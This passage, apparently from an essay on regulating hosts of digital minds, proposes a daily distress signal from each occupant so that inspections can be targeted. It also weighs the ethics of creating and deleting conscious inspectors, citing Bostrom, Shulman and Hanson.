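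Better means of escape would make some inspections unnecessary. The law could require every host to pass on a daily signal from each occupant, either "I am all right" or "send help". This too is a one-bit answer, but Mia gives it herself, so nobody has to read her mind. A regulator could then send inspectors only to hosts whose occupants asked for help or failed to respond. The signal would not protect minds too simple to use it, minds that Ben had altered, or minds he had never declared.

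The inspectors may need protection as well. Bostrom and Shulman list "frequent killing and replacement" among the features of current AI training that would be extremely unethical if applied to humans. An inspectorate that created a conscious inspector for each visit and then deleted it would be doing something similar. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember part of their life, and an inspector that returned to an earlier state might see it the same way. But if each of 100 million inspections took an hour of experience, a single round would involve about 11,400 years of experience, some of it spent watching torture. A program without consciousness would avoid this if it could recognise abuse equally well. If the inspectors were conscious, the government would also have to decide whether they counted towards the copy cap.
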